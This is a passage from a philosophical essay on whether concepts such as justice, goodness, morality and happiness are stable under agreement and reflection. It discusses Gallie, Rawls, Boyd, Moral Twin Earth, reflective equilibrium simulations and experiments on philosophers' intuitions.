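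A concept can become stable without becoming more like mathematics. The old kilogram was defined by a piece of metal, and people agreed about it for well over a century because they had agreed to defer to that object. Resembling mathematics can also help. Chess is practically a branch of mathematics, and lawmakers made adulthood easier to judge by replacing maturity with a minimum age.

Norton gives another example, the name "Jerusalem". Jews, Christians and Muslims describe the city in ways that presuppose contradictory beliefs, yet they all mean the same place because no other city comes close to fitting their descriptions. In mathematics, by contrast, someone who gets a definition slightly wrong has defined something else. The functions y = x and y = sin x both pass through the origin with the same slope, and at x = 0.1 they differ by less than 0.0002, but they are different functions.

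Unlike the name of a city, "electron" sorts things as a concept does, but it shares the name's advantage of having no close alternative to what it refers to. J. J. Thomson's measurements in 1897 were well off the modern values, but he was still measuring electrons, because there was no slightly different particle he could have been measuring. So mathematics is not the only source of stability, at least for agreement now and agreement after learning more.

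It is more plausible for new kinds of cases. Physicists could still discover a particle 1% heavier than the electron and would then have to decide what to call it. Norton's own example works best for the walled old city, since he admits that a wave of the hand would not fix the borders of a new state in open country. Chess players don't face this risk, because their rules determine every possible position in advance. Outside mathematics, people can rarely limit the possible cases so completely without changing the subject.

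The verdicts below are for people who know the relevant physics, rules or law, and several of them are close calls.

| Concept | Agreement now | After learning more | New kinds of case | Strict reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Yes, about what detectors record | Yes, for practical purposes | Unclear for accelerating observers | Fails | Passes in practice |
| Mass | Mostly, since physicists favour proper mass | Yes, after a choice between two quantities | Fast-moving bodies split the concept | Fails | Nearly passes |
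| Kilogram | Yes, through a shared consensus value | Yes, as measurements improve | The conference decides | Fails | Passes while people defer to the conference |
| Checkmate | Yes | Yes | None under fixed rules | Passes under fixed rules | Passes under fixed rules |
| Legal adulthood | Yes, within one country | Yes | Few, and lawmakers can settle them | Nearly passes for a given country and date | Passes for a given country and date |
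| And | Yes, for clear statements | Yes, after correcting slips | Unclear for vague statements | Fails because of slips | Passes for clear statements |
| Identical | Yes, about the rule | Yes, about the rule | Disputed for quantum particles | Passes as a rule only | Passes as a rule only |
| Longer than | Yes, for a given observer | Yes, after learning relativity | Fast-moving rods, which the theory settles | Fails | Passes |
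| Pain | Yes, in ordinary cases | No, for pain that does not bother the patient | Disputed | Fails | Probably fails |

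## Why are morality, justice and happiness harder cases?

People disagree about what counts as pain mainly in rare cases, such as a patient who feels a pinprick and smiles, but they disagree about justice in ordinary cases. Hilary Putnam had a colleague who thought that all government spending on welfare was morally wrong, including spending on state schools. If poor children were left illiterate as a result, he thought private charity should deal with it. Putnam thought this view gave too much weight to the right to property. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, identify the colleague as Robert Nozick and doubt that more information or clearer thinking would have brought the two philosophers to agree. State schools are among the main things that a theory of justice has to cover.

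Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet still agree that Jupiter is one. No measurement seems likely to reconcile Stern and Brown, so the lack of a decisive finding is not peculiar to justice. But astronomers can use two terms and continue their research, whereas a government has to decide whether to tax people to pay for schools. If Putnam and Nozick had called their two ideas "justice-1" and "justice-2", they would still have disagreed about which one the government should follow.

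"Just" also expresses approval. Calling a tax unjust gives people a reason to repeal it, whereas calling Pluto a dwarf planet classifies it without criticising it. So neither side in a political dispute wants to give up the word "just".

However, approval alone doesn't make a concept this contested. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that concepts such as "scientist" have two criteria, one based on what a person does and one based on a value, here the pursuit of knowledge. In a test case from *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023), George runs experiments for a company but has no interest in finding the correct answers. In such cases, people on average agreed slightly that there is a sense in which the person is a scientist, and also that ultimately he is not truly one. Phillips and Plunkett doubt that this reveals a special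 type of concept, because they found the same pattern with words that were supposed to lack a second criterion. Either way, people can disagree about George and still agree that Marie Curie was a scientist.

### Gallie's champions

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives the best-known account of concepts whose core meaning people dispute. People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera normally agree about what these words mean and can examine the paint. People who disagree about whether it is a work of art may not agree about what would make it one. Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use.

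Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles. The champions are the team that plays best rather than the team that scores most, and there are no judges and no season. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team has all of these qualities to some degree. Each team's supporters call their own team the champions, though they know what the other supporters admire. He thinks they are still arguing about one championship, because every team developed its style by imitating the same earlier team.

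He lists seven conditions. He works through them for religion, art and democracy, and says less about social justice, but they can be applied to it as follows:

1. *The concept expresses approval of an achievement.* To call a society just is to praise it.
2. *The achievement has several parts.* A just society might reward effort, keep its promises and look after people who fall ill.
3. *People can reasonably rank the parts differently.* Gallie finds two popular descriptions of social justice. On one, people get what they merit. On the other, people cooperate to produce what a worthwhile life requires, and share the products so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life.
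4. *New circumstances can change what the achievement requires, in ways that nobody can predict.* When people began to live long after they stopped working, societies had to decide what the young owed the old.
5. *Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and uses it against them.*
6. *All sides accept the authority of an original example,* which may be a tradition rather than a single case.
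7. *Competition between the sides plausibly helps to maintain or improve the achievement.* Socialist criticism might make liberals take poverty more seriously, for instance.

Gallie uses the first five conditions to define essentially contested concepts. He adds the last two to exclude mere confusion, in which people use one word for two things and would stop arguing once they noticed.

The third condition explains how people can disagree about central cases. Gallie illustrates the two descriptions of justice with two of Jesus's parables. In the parable of the talents, a master rewards the servants who made a profit with his money and punishes the one who buried it. In the parable of the vineyard, an owner pays the men who worked for one hour the same as those who worked all day. Suppose that an owner has 13 coins for two men, one of whom worked for twelve hours and the other for one, and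 that each needs 6 coins to feed his family. If hours are all that matter, the men should get 12 coins and 1. If need is all that matters, they should get 6.5 each. Someone who gives hours a weight of w and need a weight of 1 − w will pay the second man

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 6.5 = 6.5 − 5.5w.

If the two considerations count equally, he gets 3.75 coins and his family goes short. He gets the 6 coins he needs only if w is at most 1/11. Two people who know all the facts and agree that both hours and need matter will therefore disagree about the right wage unless they give them the same weights. In the threshold model of everyday concepts, tennis counts as a sport on almost any weighting, but here the right wage changes with the weighting, even though the case is ordinary. *Essentially contested concept* quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who describes such disputes as contestation "at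 the core" of a concept, and not only at its borderlines.

The sixth condition is the hardest to apply to justice. Gallie names no original example of justice. For democracy he suggests a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, but Putnam and Nozick might have disagreed about which revolts to admire. In *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, Evnine (2014) argues that other interpreters have wrongly played down this condition, which he connects with theories of reference like Putnam's. On this reading, the French Revolution might help to fix what "democracy" applies to, roughly as the liquid in lakes does for "water". But while chemists found out what samples of water had in common, we can't use laboratory tests to determine which features of the French Revolution made it democratic.

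Gallie accepts that scientific hypotheses compete too, but he thinks scientists have recognised methods for choosing between them, while no rival use of a contested concept is ever decisively defeated in the same way. He still thinks arguments about such concepts can be rational. For example, a wavering supporter might see a brilliant display of fast bowling and realise what speed can contribute to the game. Supporters of the other teams might see the merit of the same display without changing sides.

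If these disputes are endless, "justice" fails the stability test even on its weak reading. But Gallie doesn't prove that they are. In a footnote he allows that, if only his first three conditions held, experience might show one description to be more acceptable to everyone than its rivals. He thinks we could hardly expect this once the fourth condition is added, because future circumstances may reveal new merits in any of the rivals. This is a good reason to expect the disputes to last, but it doesn't show that they are "inevitably" endless, as his definition says.

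### One concept, several conceptions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a more hopeful description of such disputes. He distinguished the concept of justice, which people share, from their various conceptions of it. The shared concept is roughly that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. People's conceptions differ on which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Rawls's conception allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Nozick replied that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received from others who gave it voluntarily, however unequal the result.

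Nozick's conception leads to a third answer about the 13 coins. If both men freely agreed to their wages in advance, the owner owes them those wages, whatever their hours or needs. The owner in the parable makes much the same point when the men who worked all day complain. Gallie's two descriptions of justice therefore leave out at least one conception of it.

Ronald Dworkin used the same distinction to explain how people can follow an instruction without knowing exactly what it covers. He imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those. They might later convince him that something he hadn't thought of is unfair, or even that one of his examples was not. In Dworkin's view, this would not change his instruction, because he told them to avoid unfairness, not just what he thought unfair at the time.

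This explains how people can change their minds about justice without changing the subject, just as they can about gold, and why Rawls and Nozick were not simply talking past each other. But people can sort very few cases with the concept that Rawls says everyone shares. Under that concept, the owner should strike a proper balance between the two men's claims. Everyone can accept this because each person can read "proper" with a different w. People sort most cases with their own conceptions of justice, which they don't share.

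### Could "good" work like "water"?

Gallie asks whether goodness raises the same problem as justice. He writes that moral philosophers commonly assume that rational people who know the same facts will agree about what is good in the basic moral sense. He doubts this because people also use "good" in phrases such as "a good husband". Two people may know all the same facts about a marriage and agree that the husband was faithful, sober and hard-working, yet one calls him a good husband and the other has reservations.

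A moral naturalist can reply that some further fact makes one of them right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, the term usually refers to the view that moral facts exist and are natural facts. G. E. Moore attacked this view in 1903 with the open question argument. Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant". People who know that a thing is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so the two words can't have the same meaning. Moore thought every such definition would fail in the same way.

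Kripke's and Putnam's work on natural kinds suggested an answer. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be, even though "water" and "H₂O" don't mean the same thing. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even though we couldn't learn which one from a dictionary. Boyd (1988) developed this idea in *How to Be a Moral Realist*. On his theory, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For gold, these processes include chemists testing samples, people passing on beliefs about gold, and people deferring to experts.

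Boyd suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. These tend to support one another, much as the properties of tigers tend to occur together. As people gradually discover which ways of living meet these needs, their use of "good" improves. Väyrynen reports in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd attributes past disagreements about slavery and the divine right of kings to distorting influences such as self-interest.

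If Boyd is right, "good" resembles "gold" more than "jade", and it could pass the weak reading of the test.

Most people don't defer to experts about goodness as they do about gold. Someone who hears from a moral philosopher that eating meat is wrong may simply disagree. In *Good on Twin Earth*, the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord points out that we do not defer to scientists about moral words as we do about the names of natural kinds. Such deference helps people converge on what counts as gold, but it is largely missing for morality.

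### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons think that Boyd's theory fails even if all human beings would eventually agree. Their best-known argument adapts Putnam's story about water:

1. Suppose that on Earth, the use of "good" responds to whether an action produces the most happiness overall.
2. Moral Twin Earth is a planet much like ours. Its inhabitants also have a word "good", which they use to judge people and actions. They normally try to do what they call good, and they treat it as especially important when deciding how to act.
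3. Their use of the word, however, responds to a different property, which is whether a person could will that everyone should act in the same way.
4. On Boyd's theory, "good" therefore refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth.
5. A visitor from Earth says that killing one innocent person to save many is good, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not. On Boyd's theory both may be right, and they contradict each other no more than Oscar and his double do when they talk about water.
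6. But they do seem to contradict each other, so the theory must be wrong about "good".

In a version with Martians, Horgan and Timmons add that if the two peoples met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. By contrast, once both sides had learned the chemistry, nobody would argue with Twin Earthlings about whether XYZ is water.

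Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, replies that we should give our reactions to the Moral Twin Earth story no weight. In Putnam's story, English speakers decide whether their own word "water" applies to an unfamiliar liquid, but in the moral version they decide whether a word in an invented language means the same as one of theirs. People can speak English without being able to make that second kind of judgment. The average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many of them from a single encounter. Dowell thinks children who can use "right" would need the skills of a field linguist to tell which foreign words share its meaning.

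This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about English from an invented language. It is weaker against the real-life version of the argument, because Putnam and Nozick both spoke English and could see that they disagreed about schools without translating anything.

Väyrynen defends Boyd in another way. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to goodness only if its users are reasonably good at finding out about goodness. If the two peoples come to agree as they learn more, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and the theory gives the result that Horgan and Timmons want. If they don't, at least one of them must have begun with too many false beliefs, reasoned unreliably, or given the word a different role in their lives. Väyrynen thinks it is then no longer obvious that they are talking about the same thing.

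Others have recommended accepting that the two peoples do not disagree, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow instead deny that disagreement requires a shared meaning. They imagine people who call an action "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise. If we argued with these people about what is "right", we would be misunderstanding each other. But if the foreign word guides decisions as ours does, someone who calls giving to charity "obligatory" and someone who says it isn't can be in conflict, even if their sentences are about different properties. On this view, the conflict is between their attitudes rather than their statements.

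These replies may well save Boyd's theory of reference, but they do less to show that "good" is stable. If the Twin Earthlings count as users of our concept, people with all the facts may disagree about it for ever. If they don't count, agreement is easier to reach, but partly because the theory has excluded people who would have kept disagreeing. Boyd has a better excuse for this than most defenders of a concept would, because he applies the same general theory of reference to gold. But the analogy with water makes the exclusion look more harmless than it is. A traveller who knows that "water" means H₂O at home and XYZ abroad can drink either, but one who knows what is good in both senses still has to decide whether to kill one person to save many. Justin Clarke-Doane similarly argues in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) that someone could know both kinds of moral fact and still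 have to ask which kind to consult.

Much therefore depends on whether people on this planet are more like one community or two. Horgan and Timmons grant only for the sake of argument that all human beings would converge on one moral theory, and they don't believe it at all. Finding out whether reflection would lead people to agree requires separate evidence.

### Which rules are moral rules?

People can also disagree about which questions are moral. Since the 1970s, psychologists influenced by Elliot Turiel have asked children whether breaking different kinds of rule would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even young children tend to say that hitting someone would still be wrong, but that calling the teacher by her first name would be fine. This suggests that people learn early, and perhaps everywhere, to separate moral rules from conventions.

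Later work suggests that people draw the line between moral and non-moral rules in different places. *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain* (Sydney Levine and colleagues, 2021) compared followers of several religions. Mormons and Muslims tended to treat their own religious rules as moral ones, while Jews did not. Hindus did not seem to distinguish moral from non-moral rules in the same way. Two people could therefore agree that a believer should obey a certain food law and still disagree about whether breaking it is immoral.

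Translation makes the comparison harder. Renatas Berniūnas (2020) asked Mongolians what they associated with *yos surtakhuun*, the usual translation of "morality". Their answers did not fit Western psychologists' common assumption that morality is mainly about harm and fairness. Similarly, Emma Buchtel and colleagues (2015) found that Chinese participants were more likely to apply their word for "immoral" to uncivilised behaviour than to exceptionally harmful behaviour, while Westerners linked immorality closely to harm.

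Mongolian and Chinese people may still condemn murder as strongly as anyone, but use another word to do so. The translations may be poor, in which case speakers of these languages are not disagreeing with English speakers about what falls under "morality". But then it is uncertain whether they have the concept of morality or only several concepts that overlap with it. Poor translation does not explain Levine's results as easily, at least where members of different religions share a language.

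The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* lists the scope of moral theory among the field's subjects. Disagreement about scope matters less for the stability test than disagreement about what is wrong, because someone can classify cruelty as a sin, a crime or bad manners and still try to prevent it. But disagreement about scope does mean that "moral", like "good", has no boundary that everyone recognises.

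### Three theories of happiness

Philosophers disagree about what happiness is, although it looks like an easier case because it seems to be a state of mind and researchers measure it all the time. On one theory, being happy means having more pleasure than pain. On another, it means being satisfied with one's life as a whole. Dan Haybron defends a third, on which it means being in a good emotional condition, which includes a person's moods and how easily things upset them as well as what they are feeling at the moment.

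Good feelings and satisfaction with life usually go together, but they don't have to. Ludwig Wittgenstein was tormented for much of his life, yet shortly before he died he asked for his friends to be told that it had been wonderful. If he meant it, he was satisfied with a life that contained a great deal of misery. He could then count as happy at the end if happiness is satisfaction with life, but he had probably been unhappy for years if happiness is feeling good. Even a biographer who knew his every mood would have to choose between these theories. According to the abstract of *True Happiness* (2017), researchers have settled on a definition that combines good feelings, few bad feelings and high satisfaction with life. This works well when the three occur together, but it doesn't settle how to classify a person who has only one or two of them.

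Ordinary speakers may also take happiness to require more than a state of mind. De Freitas, Gruber and Knobe contrast the scientific definition with a view they trace to Aristotle, that someone who leads a morally bad life cannot be happy, however good they feel. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues report five studies testing whether people's judgments follow this older view. People were less willing to call a person happy if her life was morally bad, even when she had the same feelings and was equally satisfied. The effect also appeared among academic researchers, including some who study happiness. The later studies counted against the explanations that participants were merely biased against bad characters or didn't believe the characters felt as good as described.

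*Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* offers a different explanation. People may believe that someone who behaves appallingly must have something psychologically wrong with them. If so, they treat morality as evidence about the person's state of mind and not as part of happiness itself, much as gestation was once evidence of a genetic tie. In further experiments, participants considered people who mistreated outsiders with their own society's approval, so their conduct was no sign of a disturbed mind. Most participants thought these people had worse lives, but did not think they were less happy.

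That result favours the psychological view, as does an experiment by Haybron described in *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009). Participants read about someone who believes his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. They said that he was happy but lacked well-being, which is what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *The Good in Happiness*, Jonathan Phillips and his co-authors propose a compromise in which happiness is having positive states of mind when one ought to have them.

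It is hard to tell from average ratings whether people share a concept. If bad character lowers the average happiness rating, everyone may give morality a little weight, or a minority may give it a lot while the rest give it none. In the first case, people could share a concept of happiness that combines feelings and morality. In the second, they would have different concepts, and they could keep arguing about whether a contented tyrant is happy after agreeing about his feelings.

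The concept of happiness has also changed over time. Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues (2013), in *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures*, compared dictionary definitions from 30 nations and found that they most often defined happiness as good luck and favourable circumstances. American dictionaries once did too, but later replaced luck with pleasant inner states. In the older sense, Haybron's deluded man is not happy, because his circumstances are terrible. Dictionaries are an imperfect guide to what people think, and they can list an old sense long after speakers have stopped using it. Still, luck and contentment differ enough that the change looks more like a replacement than a correction.

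People's views about the value of happiness can also depend on the situation they start from. Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse to plug in. He concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine they were already in the machine. When told their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay connected, and only half wanted to leave when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

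De Brigard suspects that people tend to prefer the life they already know, whether or not it is real. His experiment weakens one popular argument for separating happiness from a good life. It doesn't directly test what counts as happiness, since someone can agree that people in the machine are happy and still not want to join them. As with Wilson's islanders, people's answers about the same machine may depend on how they first encounter it.

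### What agreement on clear cases proves

People do agree about some cases. Almost everyone thinks that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, and that a child laughing with friends is happier than one crying alone. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly. The records contained 962 moral judgments of such behaviour, and 961 were favourable.

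This is good evidence that human moralities are not arbitrary. We learn much less from it about what people think when these kinds of behaviour conflict. An official who gives his nephew a job helps a relative but doesn't divide opportunities fairly. Two societies that both praise family loyalty and fairness can still disagree about whether to dismiss him.

The example of the 13 coins shows why clear cases can't settle such questions. Suppose the owner breaks his promise to both men and gives all the coins to a rich cousin who did no work. People will condemn this whether they think wages should depend on hours, on need or on what the men agreed to, so their condemnation doesn't reveal which view they hold or what value of w they would use. Agreement about clear cases can rule out some conceptions of justice, such as the view that the powerful may take whatever they like, but it gives no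 reason to prefer one of the remaining conceptions to another.

When everyone admires a saint or an act of great self-sacrifice, the shared verdict gives people somewhere to start. Gallie thought such cases "intensify the surrounding darkness", which seems too gloomy. But people sometimes agree less than they appear to. "Gratuitous" means roughly "without good reason", so people can all condemn gratuitous cruelty while disagreeing about which cruelty has a good reason. A supporter of bullfighting can agree that gratuitous cruelty is wrong and deny that bullfights are gratuitously cruel.

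As with "mother", even real agreement about cases may not reveal the rule behind it. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus appears to define justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks whether a man should return borrowed weapons to a friend who has since gone mad. They agree that he should not, so the definition fails. Stich (2012), in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, points out that testing definitions against cases in this way makes most sense if people already know an exact rule but cannot state it. The psychological work on everyday categories suggests that people may have no such rule.

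Stich also describes how students who agree about clear cases can struggle to justify their judgments. Most of his students are sure that farmers may raise pigs for food if they treat them well, but are horrified by raising human babies for the same purpose. He asks what the relevant difference is, since an adult pig is more intelligent than a baby. Some students answer that babies have the potential to become rational adults, so he asks about babies who lack it. Others say that babies belong to our species. He then asks them to imagine that Icelanders, who write poetry and make excellent friends, turn out to be a separate species, and the students agree that it would still be wrong to eat them.

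The students have learned nothing new about pigs, but they often begin to wonder whether killing pigs for food is wrong too. A few have told Stich years later that they had been strict vegetarians ever since. They gave up their verdict about pigs but kept the one about babies, although both had seemed clear when the class began.

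## Does reflection bring people to agree?

Stich's students changed their minds about pigs because they could not find a principle that let farmers kill pigs but not babies. They could instead have kept their verdict about pigs by insisting that species matters and accepting the consequence for the Icelanders. On the weak reading of the stability test, stability depends on whether other people who had thought as much would make the same choice.

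### Adjusting judgments and principles

The students were using a rough version of a method that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it in 1955 for rules of reasoning. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. Rawls applied the idea to justice and, as Cath (2016) notes in *Reflective Equilibrium*, introduced the name in *A Theory of Justice*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes roughly these steps:

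1. Collect considered judgments, which are those a person makes when well informed, calm and without a personal stake.
2. Look for general principles that explain these judgments and extend to other cases.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise whichever seems less convincing.
4. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics.
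5. Repeat until the principles and judgments agree.

The narrow version leaves out most of the fourth step and changes the original judgments only slightly. Rawls preferred the wide version, although he doubted that anyone could consider every plausible principle and argument.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example based on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on runaway trolleys. Someone begins with three judgments:

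- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five.
- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The person then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It explains the verdicts about the judge and the bridge, but it forbids switching the trolley. If the person gives up the verdict that switching is permissible, the principle is consistent with the remaining verdicts. Thomson herself defended switching the trolley in 1985 but argued against it in 2008.

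Someone else could keep all three judgments by adopting the doctrine of double effect, roughly the view that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The worker on the side track dies as a side effect, but the plan on the bridge works only if the trolley hits the man. This person has reached equilibrium too. The two people know the same facts and began with the same judgments, but they now disagree about the switch.

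### Different starting points

People who begin with different judgments seem even less likely to agree after reflection. Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that a gambler might reach equilibrium with a bad rule, such as that black is due after a run of reds. The gambler accepts both the rule and the bets that follow from it, so nothing needs adjusting. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), consider someone whose considered judgments include a duty to kill people at random. They grant for the sake of argument that each person has only one possible end point, but deny that people who start with different judgments would reach the same one.

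According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the result may depend on the person's initial judgments or on the course of reflection. T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different results should find where their reasoning diverged and ask whether either made a worse decision there. If they find no mistake, he thinks their views may be equally justified.

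This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't support the weak reading, which requires people to give the same verdict, not just equally good ones. The method may still have another use. Brun argues in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* that it can explain how people with rival theories of a contested concept disagree without talking past each other.

### The hope of convergence

Some philosophers are more optimistic that reflection leads to agreement. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that an act is right, roughly, if all fully rational people would want it done in the circumstances. Fully rational people have no relevant false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, and have made their desires coherent. Smith thinks that when we talk about moral reasons, we assume such people would agree. If they wouldn't, he thinks, there are no moral facts. His evidence is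 that moral argument often produces agreement. People who once disagreed about slavery now largely agree, and he thinks some disputes persist because one side defers to a religious authority instead of reasoning.

Derek Parfit likewise claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain.

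Parfit's conditions make his claim hard to use here, because if two people never agree about what is just, he can always say that they have different concepts or that something has distorted their thinking.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004 as a goal for a future superhuman AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would act on these wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky needs less agreement than Smith does, since the AI can leave alone matters on which people's wishes differ. But growing up together could itself produce agreement, as a shared first encounter with an aeroplane did for Wilson's islanders, so the agreement would not show that people shared a concept beforehand.

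The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that rationality alone would make people agree. In her view, reflection can only test some of a person's values against others, and natural selection strongly influenced the values people start with, such as caring for their children. In a 2009 paper she discusses an imaginary Caligula, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, whose only ultimate aim is to make others suffer. He gets his facts right and pursues his aim consistently. Smith has to say that Caligula has made an error of reason, but Street thinks he need not have made one. David Sobel also questions Smith's argument in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999).

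The Caligula example shows at most that convergence is not guaranteed for every possible person. Real people share much of their biology and upbringing, so they might still converge. The agreement about slavery gives this some support, but laws, wars and economic change also helped end slavery, and their influence is hard to separate from that of argument.

### Agents with seven sentences

Simulations can remove such influences. Freivogel used a computer model in which an agent accepts or rejects sentences, adopts a theory, and adjusts the two in turn. The agent tries to maximise

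Z = 0.55A + 0.35S + 0.10F,

where A measures how well the theory accounts for the agent's current judgments, S how much the theory implies from how few principles, and F how close the current judgments are to the original ones. With these weights, the model gives up the verdict about the switch in the trolley example. Faithfulness to the original judgments counts for only a tenth of the total, so the agent gains more from a simple theory that fits.

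Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, and gave two agents different starting judgments for each set. Both agents accepted the same arguments and used the same weights. This is close to the weak reading, in which people share all their knowledge, except that neither agent knew what the other thought.

Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 ended in a full equilibrium, meaning that the theory matched the judgments exactly and no other state scored higher. In 10,440 of these (77%), the agent had only one such end point. In the rest, the agent could reach several, depending on how the program broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had a single end point, but the two end points were the same in only 648 pairs (27%).

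The agents moved closer together. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning their judgments could be combined without contradiction, rose from 7% to 31%. Part of this rise reflects greater consistency within agents rather than greater agreement between them, because many agents began with inconsistent judgments, which made them incompatible with everyone. But the average similarity of two agents' judgments also rose, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the pairs that began compatible, 17% ended up incompatible.

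Agreement depended heavily on how much the agents valued simple, wide-ranging theories. When Freivogel gave this value (S) a weight of 0.55, 57% of pairs ended up compatible, compared with 23% at a weight of 0.10. Agents who insist on simplicity have fewer theories to choose from, so they agree more often. But a person who thinks morality is complicated has no obvious reason to give simplicity so much weight.

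In a further test, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting judgments for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, 870 of the starting sets led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different end points. Reflection therefore ruled out most positions. But in all 30 cases, each of the seven sentences was accepted at some end point and rejected at another, so the agents did not all agree on any sentence.

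Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a whole community. They guaranteed that each agent would reach equilibrium and limited how agents could deliberate, but still found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to settle on a few equilibria. Neither model shows how often people would agree, since real people don't begin with random judgments. But Freivogel's results show that consistency, shared arguments and shared standards are not enough to guarantee agreement.

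### Thinking for longer

Reflection could leave people's judgments unchanged, bring them closer together, or drive them further apart. The weak reading is true only if reflection brings them closer together. Changing people's minds isn't enough, because two people can shift their judgments in the same direction and still disagree as much as before.

In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) found that reflection hardly changed people's judgments about stories that philosophers have written to test concepts such as knowledge. In one story, Wanda reads the correct time from a station clock that has been broken for days. Philosophers mostly deny that she knows the time, but other people are divided. In another, Kate has learned the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, goes blank in an exam, and writes down the right year without much conviction. Under ordinary conditions, more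 than 80% of people said that Kate knew the date, while only about 30% of a separate group said that she believed it. Most philosophers think nobody can know something without believing it.

The researchers tried four ways of making people think harder. They made some people wait 40 or 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for the right answer, told a third group they would have to explain their reasons, and gave a fourth a mathematical puzzle first. Across five experiments with more than 1,800 people, these measures made almost no difference. In the first experiment, the offer of money and the demand for reasons seemed to bring people closer to the philosophers' view of Wanda. When the researchers repeated these two conditions with more people, the answers shifted the other way, though the shift was clear only for the offer of money.

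Each person answered under only one condition, so we can't tell whether some people moved towards "knows" and others away from it. Such shifts wouldn't support the weak reading either. The share who said yes barely differed between conditions, so two random people were about as likely to disagree in one condition as in another.

The experiments could have missed small effects, and a minute is a short time to think about knowledge. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that the judgments that matter come from dialogue in which someone varies the examples, draws out implications and asks for reasons. Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this kind of reflection.

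### Do experts do better?

Professional philosophers have had years of such dialogue. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. Each read two stories about a runaway boxcar. In one, someone switched the boxcar onto a side track. In the other, someone either pushed a person in front of it or dropped them there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

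The order of the stories made a large difference. The share of participants who gave switching and pushing the same rating was 24% when the side-track story came first and 45% when it came second. The average rating for switching was 3.2 (slightly good) in the first order and 4.2 (slightly bad) in the second.

Philosophers were about as susceptible as the other academics. The effect was no smaller among ethics specialists, or among the 40% of philosophers who said they had a stable opinion on the subject before the experiment. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed such findings.

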